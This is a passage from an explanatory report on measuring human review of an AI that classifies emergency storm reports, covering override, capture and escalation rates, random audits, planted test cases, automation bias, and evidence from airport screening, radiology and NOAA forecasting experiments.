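Suppose 1,000 storm reports reach the county during one shift. The process engine sends 200 of them to a person, and the reviewers change the AI's label on 30. The shift manager could truthfully give three intervention rates: 20% (the share of all reports that were reviewed), 15% (the share of reviewed reports whose label was changed) or 3% (the share of all reports whose label was changed). A supplier that wants to show that its AI needs little help would choose 3%, and an agency that wants to show that it supervises the AI closely would prefer 20%.

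*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 397 tasks for testing how AI agents work with people, defines the human intervention rate differently, as the human share of the steps in an interaction. If an AI asks a resident seven questions and a dispatcher asks three, the rate is 30%, whether or not the dispatcher changed anything. An intervention rate therefore means little unless the publisher also gives its numerator and denominator.

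### Five rates from one shift

The counts below are invented, because emergency services do not seem to publish enough detail to work out all five rates for a real shift.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | In this shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Classifications that a person looked at | All AI classifications | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Override rate | Classifications that the reviewer changed | Reviewed classifications | 30 / 200 = 15% |
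| Escalation rate | Cases passed on because the reviewer could not decide or two reviewers disagreed | Cases sent to review | 12 / 200 = 6% |
| Timeout rate | Cases that the first reviewer did not finish in time | Cases sent to review | 38 / 200 = 19% |
| Capture rate | AI errors that review corrected | All AI errors, reviewed or not | 24 / 50 = 48% |

The supervisor settled all 50 undecided and late cases. If the county counted late cases as escalations too, its escalation rate would be 25% instead of 6%. A timeout rate could also mean the share of cases that nobody answered, which was zero in this shift. In a worse shift, some cases would go to review and expire without an answer. Those cases belong in the timeout rate but not in the review rate, because nobody looked at them.

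Random audits should also be counted separately. After the shift, an auditor checks 100 of the 800 reports that proceeded without review. Counting these checks as reviews would raise the review rate to 30%, even though they came too late to affect the response.

### How many of the AI's errors did review correct?

The county can calculate the first four rates from the log. For the capture rate, it also has to find out which labels were wrong. Suppose it checks all 200 reviewed reports and finds that 24 of the 30 changes corrected an AI error and 6 replaced a correct label with a wrong one. It also finds that the reviewers left 10 wrong labels unchanged, so the AI had made 34 errors in the reports they saw.

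The auditor finds 2 wrong labels in the sample of 100. If the other automatic cases are similar, the 800 contain about 16 errors.

| | AI label right | AI label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, label kept | 160 | 10 |
| Reviewed, label changed | 6 | 24 |
| Not reviewed (estimate) | 784 | 16 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

Reviewers corrected 24 of about 50 errors, or 48%. That figure is the product of two rates that the county can improve separately. The engine sent 68% of the errors to a person (34 of 50), and reviewers corrected 71% of those (24 of 34). Better routing would raise the share of errors that reach a person, and more time or training might raise the share that reviewers correct.

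Two errors in a sample of 100 give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or from 2 to 56 errors among the 800, so the capture rate could be as low as 27% or as high as 67%. If the true error rate were 7%, an auditor who drew 100 cases would still find two or fewer errors about one time in forty. After ten similar shifts, with 20 errors in 1,000 audited cases, the range for the capture rate would narrow to between 41% and 55%. An audit of 100 cases that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

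The capture rate also leaves out the six errors that the reviewers introduced. With those included, 32 reports had a wrong label after the shift's reviews, down from 50. Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less harm, because the county counts a needless dispatch as 5 units of harm and a missed threat as 100. If all 24 corrections removed false alarms and all six mistakes changed a real threat to "no life threat", review prevented 120 units of harm and caused 600.

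The county should therefore count upgrades to "life threat" separately from downgrades. *An Emergency Disposal Decision-making Method with Human–Machine Collaboration* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that would make this easy. Software lists the places in a warehouse or factory that need an emergency response, and a person can add a place, delete one or reset the whole list. Adding a place corrects a suspected miss, and deleting one corrects a suspected false alarm.

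A measure of rescued failures can mislead by itself because it leaves out new errors, as a result from HAS-BENCH shows. Its "rescue rate" is the share of tasks an AI failed alone that it then solved with a human taking part. On 31 airline booking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 7.7% (2 of the 26 tasks it had failed). But it solved only three tasks with help, compared with five alone, so four of its five earlier successes became failures. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it also played the human in these tests. A rescue rate would leave out new errors with real people too, so a service that publishes its capture rate should also publish the number of new errors.

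### What does a low override rate mean?

Suppose that in another shift, reviewers change 6 of 200 labels, all correctly, for an override rate of 3%. They missed 1 error if the AI made 7, and 28 if it made 34. The override rate is the same in both cases because its formula does not include the errors that reviewers overlook.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the Dutch data protection authority recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an algorithm's output, but only as a starting point. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be a reason to investigate. A fall from 15% to 3% is harder to interpret, because the supplier may have improved the model or tired reviewers may have started to accept all of its output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that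 declining disagreement can be a sign of growing acquiescence.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, because they may be changing correct labels. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews as well as the rates, and having someone examine individual cases.

The county's log already contains some of this information. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. In the county, for example, a reviewer might go from replaying the recording in most possible life threats to replaying it in hardly any. Their position paper did not test these signals, and a short review may mean an easy case. The signals can help a supervisor decide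 whose cases to check, but they can't show whether the answers were right.

### What does a falling review rate mean?

Suppose the county's review rate falls from 20% to 12% in a month. The model may have improved, but the rate could also have fallen because someone raised the threshold, the supplier released a version that is more confident but no more accurate, or the month's reports were easier to classify.

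The county can separate these explanations by running both versions of the model on a fixed set of old reports and applying both the old and new thresholds to each version's scores. If the new model with the old threshold still sends about 20% of the old reports to review, the model is not the reason for the fall. If it sends 12%, the model's scores have changed, though they may not have become more accurate.

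To find out whether accuracy has changed, the county has to compare random audits from before and after the change. Of every 1,000 reports, 880 are now automatic, up from 800. At the old error rate of 2%, they would contain about 18 errors instead of 16. If the estimate from the audits is 40, the lower review rate has saved staff time by letting more errors through. The first audit had a wide interval, so the county would need several shifts of audits to tell 18 from 40 with any confidence.

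### Extra measurements

Four kinds of check supply information that the log lacks:

| Check | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of automatic cases | Errors that never reached a reviewer | Needs large samples when errors are rare |
| Planted test case | Whether reviewers catch a known error | Reviewers may recognise the test |
| Blind second review | Errors that reviewers left or introduced | Two people can make the same mistake |
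| Outcome follow-up | What the emergency turned out to be | Often impossible for reports filed as routine |

**Planted test cases.** The county can put a report with a deliberately wrong label into the review queue and record whether the reviewer corrects it. The engine has to keep test reports separate from real ones so that no crew drives to an invented address.

Airports have long done this with baggage, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. The principle is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 passage by Broadbent on radar monitors and industrial inspection.

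The largest analysis of such tests shows how many a fair score requires. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

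*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula fitted the airport's data well. On average, a screener needed 125 planted images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8 required 214 images, and 0.9 required 481. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the county would add about six tests to the 200 reviews in a shift, or three for each of its two reviewers. Each reviewer would reach 100 tests after 33 shifts and 214 after about 70. The airport's figures depend on how much its screeners differed in skill, so the county might need more tests or fewer. Either way, it will be able to measure the team's performance long before it can fairly judge one person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual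 Screener Performance* also recommends pooling the data and using a large library of test items that resemble the real threats.

Test items can become too easy. At the airport, the average detection rate rose above 90% over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or had seen the same images before. With nearly everyone close to the maximum, the tests distinguished less well between screeners, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

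Screeners also do better on planted images than on real objects. The airport sent people through its checkpoints with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored higher on planted images were more likely to find the real items, so the planted tests measure a relevant skill. But a screener who detects 90% of planted images will probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats. The county should likewise use its own test scores to compare months or teams, not to estimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

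The county could make its tests realistic by using past calls that the AI got wrong, with the names and addresses changed. Some tests should carry a correct label, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by changing every label. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, counted false alarms and correct rejections as well as hits and misses. The county also has to exclude the tests from its ordinary rates. If reviewers corrected six planted errors in a shift, counting them would raise the override rate from 15% to 17.5%.

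A planted case in the queue tests only the reviewer. A staff member can also test the transcription, model and routing by phoning in a scripted emergency, much as an airport tests its screening by sending someone through with a hidden knife. The centre should do this on a quiet day and have someone ready to stop the dispatch.

Rechecking all 200 reviewed reports would double the work, so the county can limit blind second reviews to the 30 changed labels and a random 34 of the 170 labels that reviewers kept. Each of those 34 represents five reports, so if the second reviewer finds two wrong labels among them, the estimate for all 170 kept labels is 10 wrong.

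The second reviewer should not see the AI's label or the first reviewer's answer, because either could influence them. Hiding the label also lets the county test whether ordinary reviewers defer to the AI. If people who can't see the label disagree with the AI on 17% of reports, while ordinary reviewers change only 3%, the ordinary reviewers are probably accepting labels they would have rejected if they had judged the reports on their own. The second reviewer also needs the recording, because two people who read the same faulty transcript tend to agree on the wrong answer.

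**Outcome follow-up** can reveal errors that no reviewer could find in the recording, through the crew's findings, the hospital's diagnosis or a call back to the resident. Crews don't respond to reports filed as routine, so the county will overlook most urgent reports wrongly filed that way unless it calls back a random sample of the residents who got no crew.

### Who decides which answer was right?

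Every rate that involves errors depends on a reference answer, the label that the service treats as correct when it scores the AI and the reviewer.

Treating the reviewer's answer as correct is the easiest choice, but it makes the reviewer right by definition. In the example shift, all 30 changes would count as corrections and the 10 errors that reviewers overlooked would go unrecorded, so reviewers would seem to have caught every error in the classifications they reviewed. If the supplier then trains the model on those answers, the model will also learn the six wrong changes, and Guo and colleagues warn that such errors can cascade.

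Using the outcome avoids this, but can be unfair to everyone involved. If a caller reports crushing chest pain and the crew finds indigestion, "life threat" was still the right label, because nobody could have known better from the recording. To judge its reviewers, the county needs a reference answer based on what the caller said. It also needs the outcome, to judge whether the service as a whole finds the people who need help. If the resident in the tree call never mentioned the parent upstairs, the decision could be reasonable given what the resident said and still count as a miss based on the outcome.

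To get the answer based on the call, the county can ask three experienced people to label the recording independently, without telling them the outcome. Knowing that a patient died would make the warning signs in the call seem more obvious than they were. If at least two of them agree, their answer becomes the reference. If all three give different answers, one of them being "cannot tell", a senior clinician or dispatcher decides.

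Experts disagree often enough for the choice of rule to matter. To check the quality of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had three people rate each of 79 test scenarios on several points, using a three-step scale. All three agreed on 78% of the ratings, and at least two agreed on 97%. Emergency calls may produce more or less disagreement. If the county kept only the unanimous cases, it would remove the hardest ones and make both the AI and the reviewers look better than they are.

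Some cases will never have a reference answer, and the county should report them as unknown. It can show how much they matter by calculating the rate twice, counting the unknown changes first as right and then as wrong. Suppose the panel can't settle 6 of the 24 changes that the county counted as right. If all six changes were wrong, the AI made 44 errors and review corrected 18 of them, so the capture rate is 41% instead of 48%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from the audit.

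If the unknown cases could move the result much further, the county may have to admit that it doesn't know the rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, treat this as a legitimate finding. Their method gives no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also identify the common mistake of treating missing data as if no harm occurred. A county could easily make that mistake if it never calls back the residents whose reports it filed as routine.

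### Weighting an audit

A simple random sample wastes much of the auditor's time on minor reports, such as branches on lawns. The county can audit a larger share of the risky reports, as long as it corrects for this by weighting each audited report by the number of reports it represents.

Suppose 100 of the 800 automatic reports mention an injury. The auditor checks 50 of these and 50 of the other 700, and finds five errors in the first group and one in the second. Each audited injury report represents two reports, and each of the other audited reports represents 14, so the correct estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 14, or 24 errors. Treating all 100 audited reports alike would give an error rate of 6%, or 48 errors.

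This method gives a more precise figure for the reports that mention an injury, where a miss is most likely to matter, and a less precise one for the rest. If the auditor had found no error in the larger group, the total would have dropped from 24 to 10. The county also has to give every automatic report some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a group that the auditor never samples.

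### Comparing calm days with surges

A storm changes the mix of reports, and this can move the override rate even if the model and the reviewers perform as before. Suppose wind and bad connections make many recordings noisy:

| | Calm day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recordings reviewed | 160 | 100 |
| Labels changed on clear recordings | 8 (5%) | 4 (4%) |
| Noisy recordings reviewed | 40 | 100 |
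| Labels changed on noisy recordings | 12 (30%) | 24 (24%) |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 14% |

The overall rate went up, although reviewers changed a smaller share of the labels on both kinds of recording. To compare the two days fairly, the county can apply the storm's rates to the calm day's mix: 80% × 4% + 20% × 24% = 8%. With the same mix of recordings, the override rate fell from 10% to 8%. Reviewers might have been hurried, which the county could check with blind second reviews of the storm's cases.

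The surge settings also distort the comparison. When the queue is long, the county stops reviewing reports with a threat probability between 0.01 and 0.03. Reviewers seldom change the labels on these reports, so leaving them out raises the override rate. The county should compare override rates only for score ranges that it reviewed on both days.

Audits need separate samples for calm days and storms. Most days are calm, so if the county pools a year's audits, the result will mainly reflect how the model handles ordinary reports. Auditing 100 cases from each major storm would be enough to detect a jump in the error rate from 2% to 15%, but not a rise from 2% to 4%.

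Counts without a denominator are the least useful for such comparisons. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded AI incidents depends on how widely a system is used, how often its use causes harm, and how likely people are to report the harm. If complaints about missed emergencies triple after a storm, the county may have handled three times as many reports, or residents may have complained more because the storm was in the news. Dividing complaints by reports corrects for the number of reports but not for the news coverage.

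### What happens when a rate becomes a target?

Once managers set a target for a measure, people change their behaviour to meet it, and the measure becomes less informative. This is Goodhart's law, and Mitchell and her co-authors warn that it applies to measures of human oversight.

If the county required an override rate of at least 10% to show that reviewers were paying attention, reviewers would have a reason to change some borderline labels. If it set a maximum of 5% to show that the model was good, they would have a reason to let errors stand. A manager can quickly meet a target for a lower review rate by moving the threshold. Reviewers can meet a target for fewer timeouts by pressing "cannot tell" just before the limit, which moves the late cases into the escalation rate.

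Even the capture rate can mislead in this way, because its denominator depends on how hard the county looks for errors. If the auditor checked only the labels with the highest confidence and found nothing wrong, the 16 estimated errors would drop out of the denominator and the capture rate would rise from 48% to 71%, even though no additional caller would have received help.

Individual targets are riskier because individual scores are uncertain. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the last half-year that Buser and colleagues analysed, 82% of screeners had not seen enough planted images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Some of them could have received a reward or a penalty largely through luck.

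Speed targets can discourage reviewers from overriding the AI, because agreeing takes one click while disagreeing may require a callback and a written reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of reviewers who are measured on throughput. Mitchell and her co-authors would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations.

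If the override rate moves outside its usual range for similar reports, the county would do better to have someone read a sample of cases and find out why than to enforce a firm limit. A firm limit makes more sense for missed threats among the reports that nobody reviewed, provided that a person outside the shift draws the audit sample and the county compares the upper end of the result's interval with the limit.

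### Can there be too much human input?

A target for more intervention assumes human input helps, or at least does no harm. HAS-BENCH offers some evidence against this assumption. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks with two levels of human involvement. In one, the AI and a simulated human worked as equal partners. In the other, the simulated human took a stronger lead and supplied prepared information at a fixed point, without waiting for the AI to ask.

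When the human took a stronger lead, the success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% on the coding tasks and from 66.7% to 70% on the research tasks. Across both sets, the AI solved 27 tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved there. On the research tasks, the human share of the steps doubled, but the AI solved only one more task overall, with eight newly solved and seven lost.

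An AI judge then attributed seven of the 13 new failures to premature intervention and six to redundant or distracting input. It attributed none to misleading information or to the AI using the input incorrectly. Nearly all the premature interventions were in research tasks, and nearly all the redundant or distracting input was in coding tasks. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulated human followed a fixed schedule, whereas a real reviewer can wait for the right moment.

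Across the benchmark, a larger human share of the steps also did not consistently bring a larger benefit. In retail tasks, simulated humans working with GPT-4.1 mini took 27% of the steps, and the success rate rose from 10.6% to 39.4%. In bargaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, simulated humans took 93.7% of the steps, and no task succeeded.

Both kinds of failure could occur in the county. A reviewer who settles on "no life threat" before the resident has finished speaking may never hear that a parent is upstairs. A reviewer who calls back to confirm an address already on the screen keeps the resident on the phone and delays the next case. The log would record either action as human involvement, so the county has to read the records of some interventions as well as count them.

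## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

In the county's example shift, reviewers corrected 24 of the 34 wrong labels they saw, or 71%. That figure is invented, and no emergency service appears to have published a real one. The closest comparisons come from medicine, and they vary widely. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and presumably caught the rest. In an experiment with mammograms, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI had suggested a wrong one.

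Reviewers may trust the AI too much or too little. Their attention may fade, or they may see so few real emergencies that they stop expecting one. Fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, repeatedly warning staff about the AI's errors may teach them to ignore its correct alarms.

### Agreeing with a wrong label

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer reads about the parent upstairs and still keeps the label "no life threat". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. For example, a call taker might not ask whether someone is breathing because no alert appeared.

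Dratsch and co-authors measured errors of commission in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
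|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The table compares how the radiologists did with good and bad advice, but not how they would have done without advice, so part of each gap may come from the good advice helping them.

The experiment closest to emergency dispatch is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between medical help and the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Participants who worked without AI showed no measurable bias. Others received recommendations from a model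 that the researchers had deliberately biased. In that group, the odds that a clinician called the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. That ratio would raise a 40% chance of a police call to 51%. The ratio for non-experts was 1.55, so clinical training gave little protection.

### Long watches and rare emergencies

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Watching a wildfire camera is similar, because usually nothing happens for hours. Mackworth's figures may not apply to a reviewer who opens a new transcript every few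 minutes, because that job is more varied.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as one set, in which half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity is the most likely explanation, though people may also read more carefully when they know they are in a study.

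Many emergencies are rare too. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of emergency calls, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of them, according to *To explain or not to explain*. Rarity may cause some of these misses, but dispatchers also have to rely on bystanders' descriptions. The county's cost rule is designed to send reviewers many reports that look almost safe, which adds to the problem. Planted test cases might help a little by making threats less rare in the queue.

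### Distrust after false alarms

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave undergraduates alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. This is dangerous if people can't tell which alarms are true. When a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of all alarms will miss about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

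The kind of errors the AI makes matters, as well as how many there are. Shams, in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management*, cites 2006 research in which people became less willing to rely on automation after it failed at simple tasks. A reviewer who sees the AI label a wrong-number call as a life threat may start to doubt its harder judgements, even if those are good.

Weather forecasters reacted this way in 2015, when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tested software that marked possible tornadoes on a map. The software marked too many, so the forecasters deleted its areas, drew their own and recommended that people keep drawing tornado areas by hand. Their distrust was reasonable, but it meant they lost the time that the software should have saved.

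Distrust of that tool hasn't kept AI out of tornado forecasting. The University of Oklahoma (2025) reports that forecasters now receive real-time tornado probabilities from a newer AI system, TORP, and have used them in warning decisions.

### NOAA's experiments with shared forecasting

The tornado test belonged to a series that NOAA ran from 2014 to 2017 in its Hazardous Weather Testbed, a laboratory in Oklahoma where forecasters try new tools on past and live storms. Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, summarise the results from 30 forecasters. Software drew an area around each storm, moved it as the storm moved, and estimated the probability of severe weather. Forecasters could work at four levels of automation:

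1. The forecaster makes the whole forecast by hand.
2. The forecaster controls the area, and the software can supply the other parts.
3. The software controls the area, and the forecaster can change the other parts.
4. The software makes the whole forecast.

Forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts by hand in 2015, but in 2016 they let the software control the forecast area in more than 80%. The underlying thunderstorm model had changed little, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the tools for taking control from the software and giving it back. A service that sees its override rate fall should therefore also check whether its interface has changed.

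When forecasters shared responsibility for a forecast with the software in 2016, they rewrote the discussion text and adjusted the probability in more than 80% of cases but changed the area in only about 10%. They tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones. Emergency managers in the 2017 test gave the written discussion the highest possible rating for importance, so the forecasters were putting effort into something their audience valued.

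**Workload.** In *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020), nine forecasters in the 2016 test rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average was 58 for tornadoes, which had no automated areas, compared with 44 for severe thunderstorms and 47 for lightning, which had them. Tornadoes are also more dangerous and need closer watching, so automation explains at most part of the difference. When many small storms formed and faded quickly, workload was higher for the automated thunderstorm task (48) than for the manual tornado task (40).

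Forecasters said they could comfortably manage four or five areas at a time. Taking over an area from the software raised their workload because they then had to maintain it until it expired. This made them reluctant to correct the software. The following year, NOAA added a way to return an area to automation. The county could have the same problem if a reviewer who changes a label has to handle the case from then on.

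**Forecast quality.** Karstens and colleagues did not compare accuracy across the four levels, but two related studies offer some evidence. The first, *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015), found that forecasters' probability forecasts for two hailstorms were more skilful than ordinary warnings. Compared with the forecasters, the automated forecasts gave more reliable probabilities and falsely warned a smaller area, but scored worse on other standard measures.

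Harrison (2018), in *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm*, took 2,428 warnings that nine forecasters had issued in the 2017 test and recalculated them without the forecasters' changes:

| Version of the warnings | Share that contained a report of severe weather | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As the forecasters issued them | 75% | 25% |
| Without the extra margin that forecasters added around storms | 69% | 31% |
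| With the software's areas and movement only | 70% | 30% |

All three versions detected about 60% of the severe weather reports. The forecasters' advantage disappeared without the extra margin, which suggests that they improved the hit rate mainly by warning a larger area. That may be sensible, but it also warns more people who will see no severe weather. The software's version did slightly better 20 to 30 minutes ahead, and the forecasters' version did better beyond about 35 or 40 minutes.

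The sample included only 41 severe weather reports from three past events. In the third version, a person still chose which storms to warn about and for how long, so Harrison's results can't show what would happen if the software made those choices too.

*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in the same testbed, run in 2022, that compared forecasters with and without AI guidance. Each day for five weeks, researchers randomly split participants into two groups. Both groups had the same weather model, but only one also had AI probabilities for tornadoes, hail and wind. On a score that combines detections with false alarms, professional forecasters with AI did 20% to 25% better than those without it for hail and wind, and over 50% better for tornadoes, though few tornadoes occurred. Non-professional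 participants with AI did about as well as professionals without it, or better.

The AI did not reduce the workload. Participants who had it reported looking at more forecast products than those who didn't, and they were not significantly more confident. Flora and colleagues compared people with AI to people without it, so the AI might have done even better alone.

### When does a person improve on the AI?

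Most studies of human review test whether AI helps a person, but a service that already has an AI also needs to know whether the person helps the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, answered both questions with a statistical summary of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

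*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so adding people made its results slightly worse.

The county's figures show how this can happen. Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of the labels that people review. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *s* of its correct labels. Review raises accuracy only if

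*c*(1 − *a*) > *sa*.

In the example shift, reviewers corrected 71% of the AI's wrong labels (*c*) and spoiled 3.6% of its correct ones (*s*, 6 of 166). At those rates, review raises accuracy as long as the AI is right on less than about 95% of the reviewed labels. It was right on 83%. If a new model were right on 98% of 200 labels, reviewers would correct about three of its four errors and spoil about seven correct labels.

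Review could still be worthwhile in that case. If the three corrections found real threats and the seven mistakes sent crews to harmless reports, then on the county's scale review would prevent 300 units of harm and cause 35. The result depends on which labels reviewers wrongly change, so a service with a very accurate model should examine those changes closely.

An earlier analysis by the same researchers, covering 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, found that a person and an AI working together outperformed either one alone when the person was the stronger of the two. According to a summary of the analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairs did worse than the better partner on decisions but gained when creating content. Reviewing a label is a decision, so the less favourable result applies to emergency services. As models improve, the person will also be the stronger partner on fewer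 tasks.

A person and an AI may do better together when they handle different parts of a task, as pairs did in the 2026 analysis. Selective review divides the work similarly, because people see the reports on which the AI is least reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause, since the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. The results also varied greatly between studies, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone.

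Human review may not help even on unfamiliar cases, such as the first hours of an unusual flood. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike its training data. The study used older AI and did not involve emergencies, but it is a reason to test local staff on unusual reports before relying on them.

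Emergency medicine has a more encouraging result on hard cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists' results in detecting subtle cases of collapsed lung on images improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI. The comparison is with the doctors working alone, so it doesn't show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

### Which remedies work?

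There is some direct evidence that **judging before seeing the AI's label** helps reviewers catch its mistakes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 laypeople in Spain received wrong advice from an AI while deciding whether defendants were guilty. They were more accurate when they judged the case before seeing the advice. But wrong advice can still mislead people who judge first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants assessed X-rays before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

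**Describing a danger instead of recommending an action** takes no extra time. Some of Adam and colleagues' participants saw advice to call the police, while others saw only a flag that a call carried a risk of violence. The biased model's advice led both clinicians and non-experts to treat African-American and Muslim men differently, but its flags did not. When the model was unbiased, however, a recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that non-experts did so by 2.87, while a flag had no clear effect on them. Unbiased flags still had some effect on clinicians. The county might therefore show "possible injury: person not answering" instead of "send a crew", and test whether reviewers still act on it.

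**Showing uncertainty** could help reviewers decide when to check more closely. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were accurate 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. The developers are now adding indicators of the model's certainty to the screen. Flora and colleagues credit their AI group's better forecasts to the explicit probabilities, but they did not test the same guidance without probabilities. The county should show reviewers its corrected probabilities, not the model's raw scores.

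**Explanations** have mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it explained its answers, but they did not report a similar link between explanations and whether a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. Adam and colleagues cite experiments in which making a model easier to interpret didn't help people detect its mistakes and sometimes made them worse at it. Participants in Flora and colleagues' study said that explanatory graphics helped them understand the AI but added to their work. For a dispatcher, the cued recording on the county's screen is probably more useful than a paragraph about how the model reached its label.

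**Requiring a reason for agreement** would make agreeing as much work as disagreeing. No study of dispatchers appears to have tested this. Reviewers could also paste in the same sentence every time, which would add delay without helping the county learn why they agreed.

In Mackworth's experiments, **shorter watches** prevented the decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This schedule doesn't delay cases, but it requires two people for each post. A service that can't afford that could rotate staff between watching cameras and answering calls, though a change of task may refresh people less than a rest does.

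**Training on AI errors** also takes no time during a call. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest neither. The warning about errors made students less likely to take on the AI's bias. The county could show reviewers real errors from its audits, such as transcripts that lost the word "not", so that they would know what to check. A general warning might only make them suspicious of everything.

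**Two independent reviewers** help most if neither sees the AI's label. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were wrong on 54.5% of the mammograms that came with an incorrect suggestion. If two such radiologists made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 30% of those images (0.545 × 0.545). The real figure would probably be higher, since both would see the same suggestion.

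### The time that remedies cost

Even small delays add up when reviewers are busy. The table applies the county's queue formula to an ordinary storm, with 30 cases an hour and two reviewers who each take three minutes per case. The added seconds in the table are guesses.

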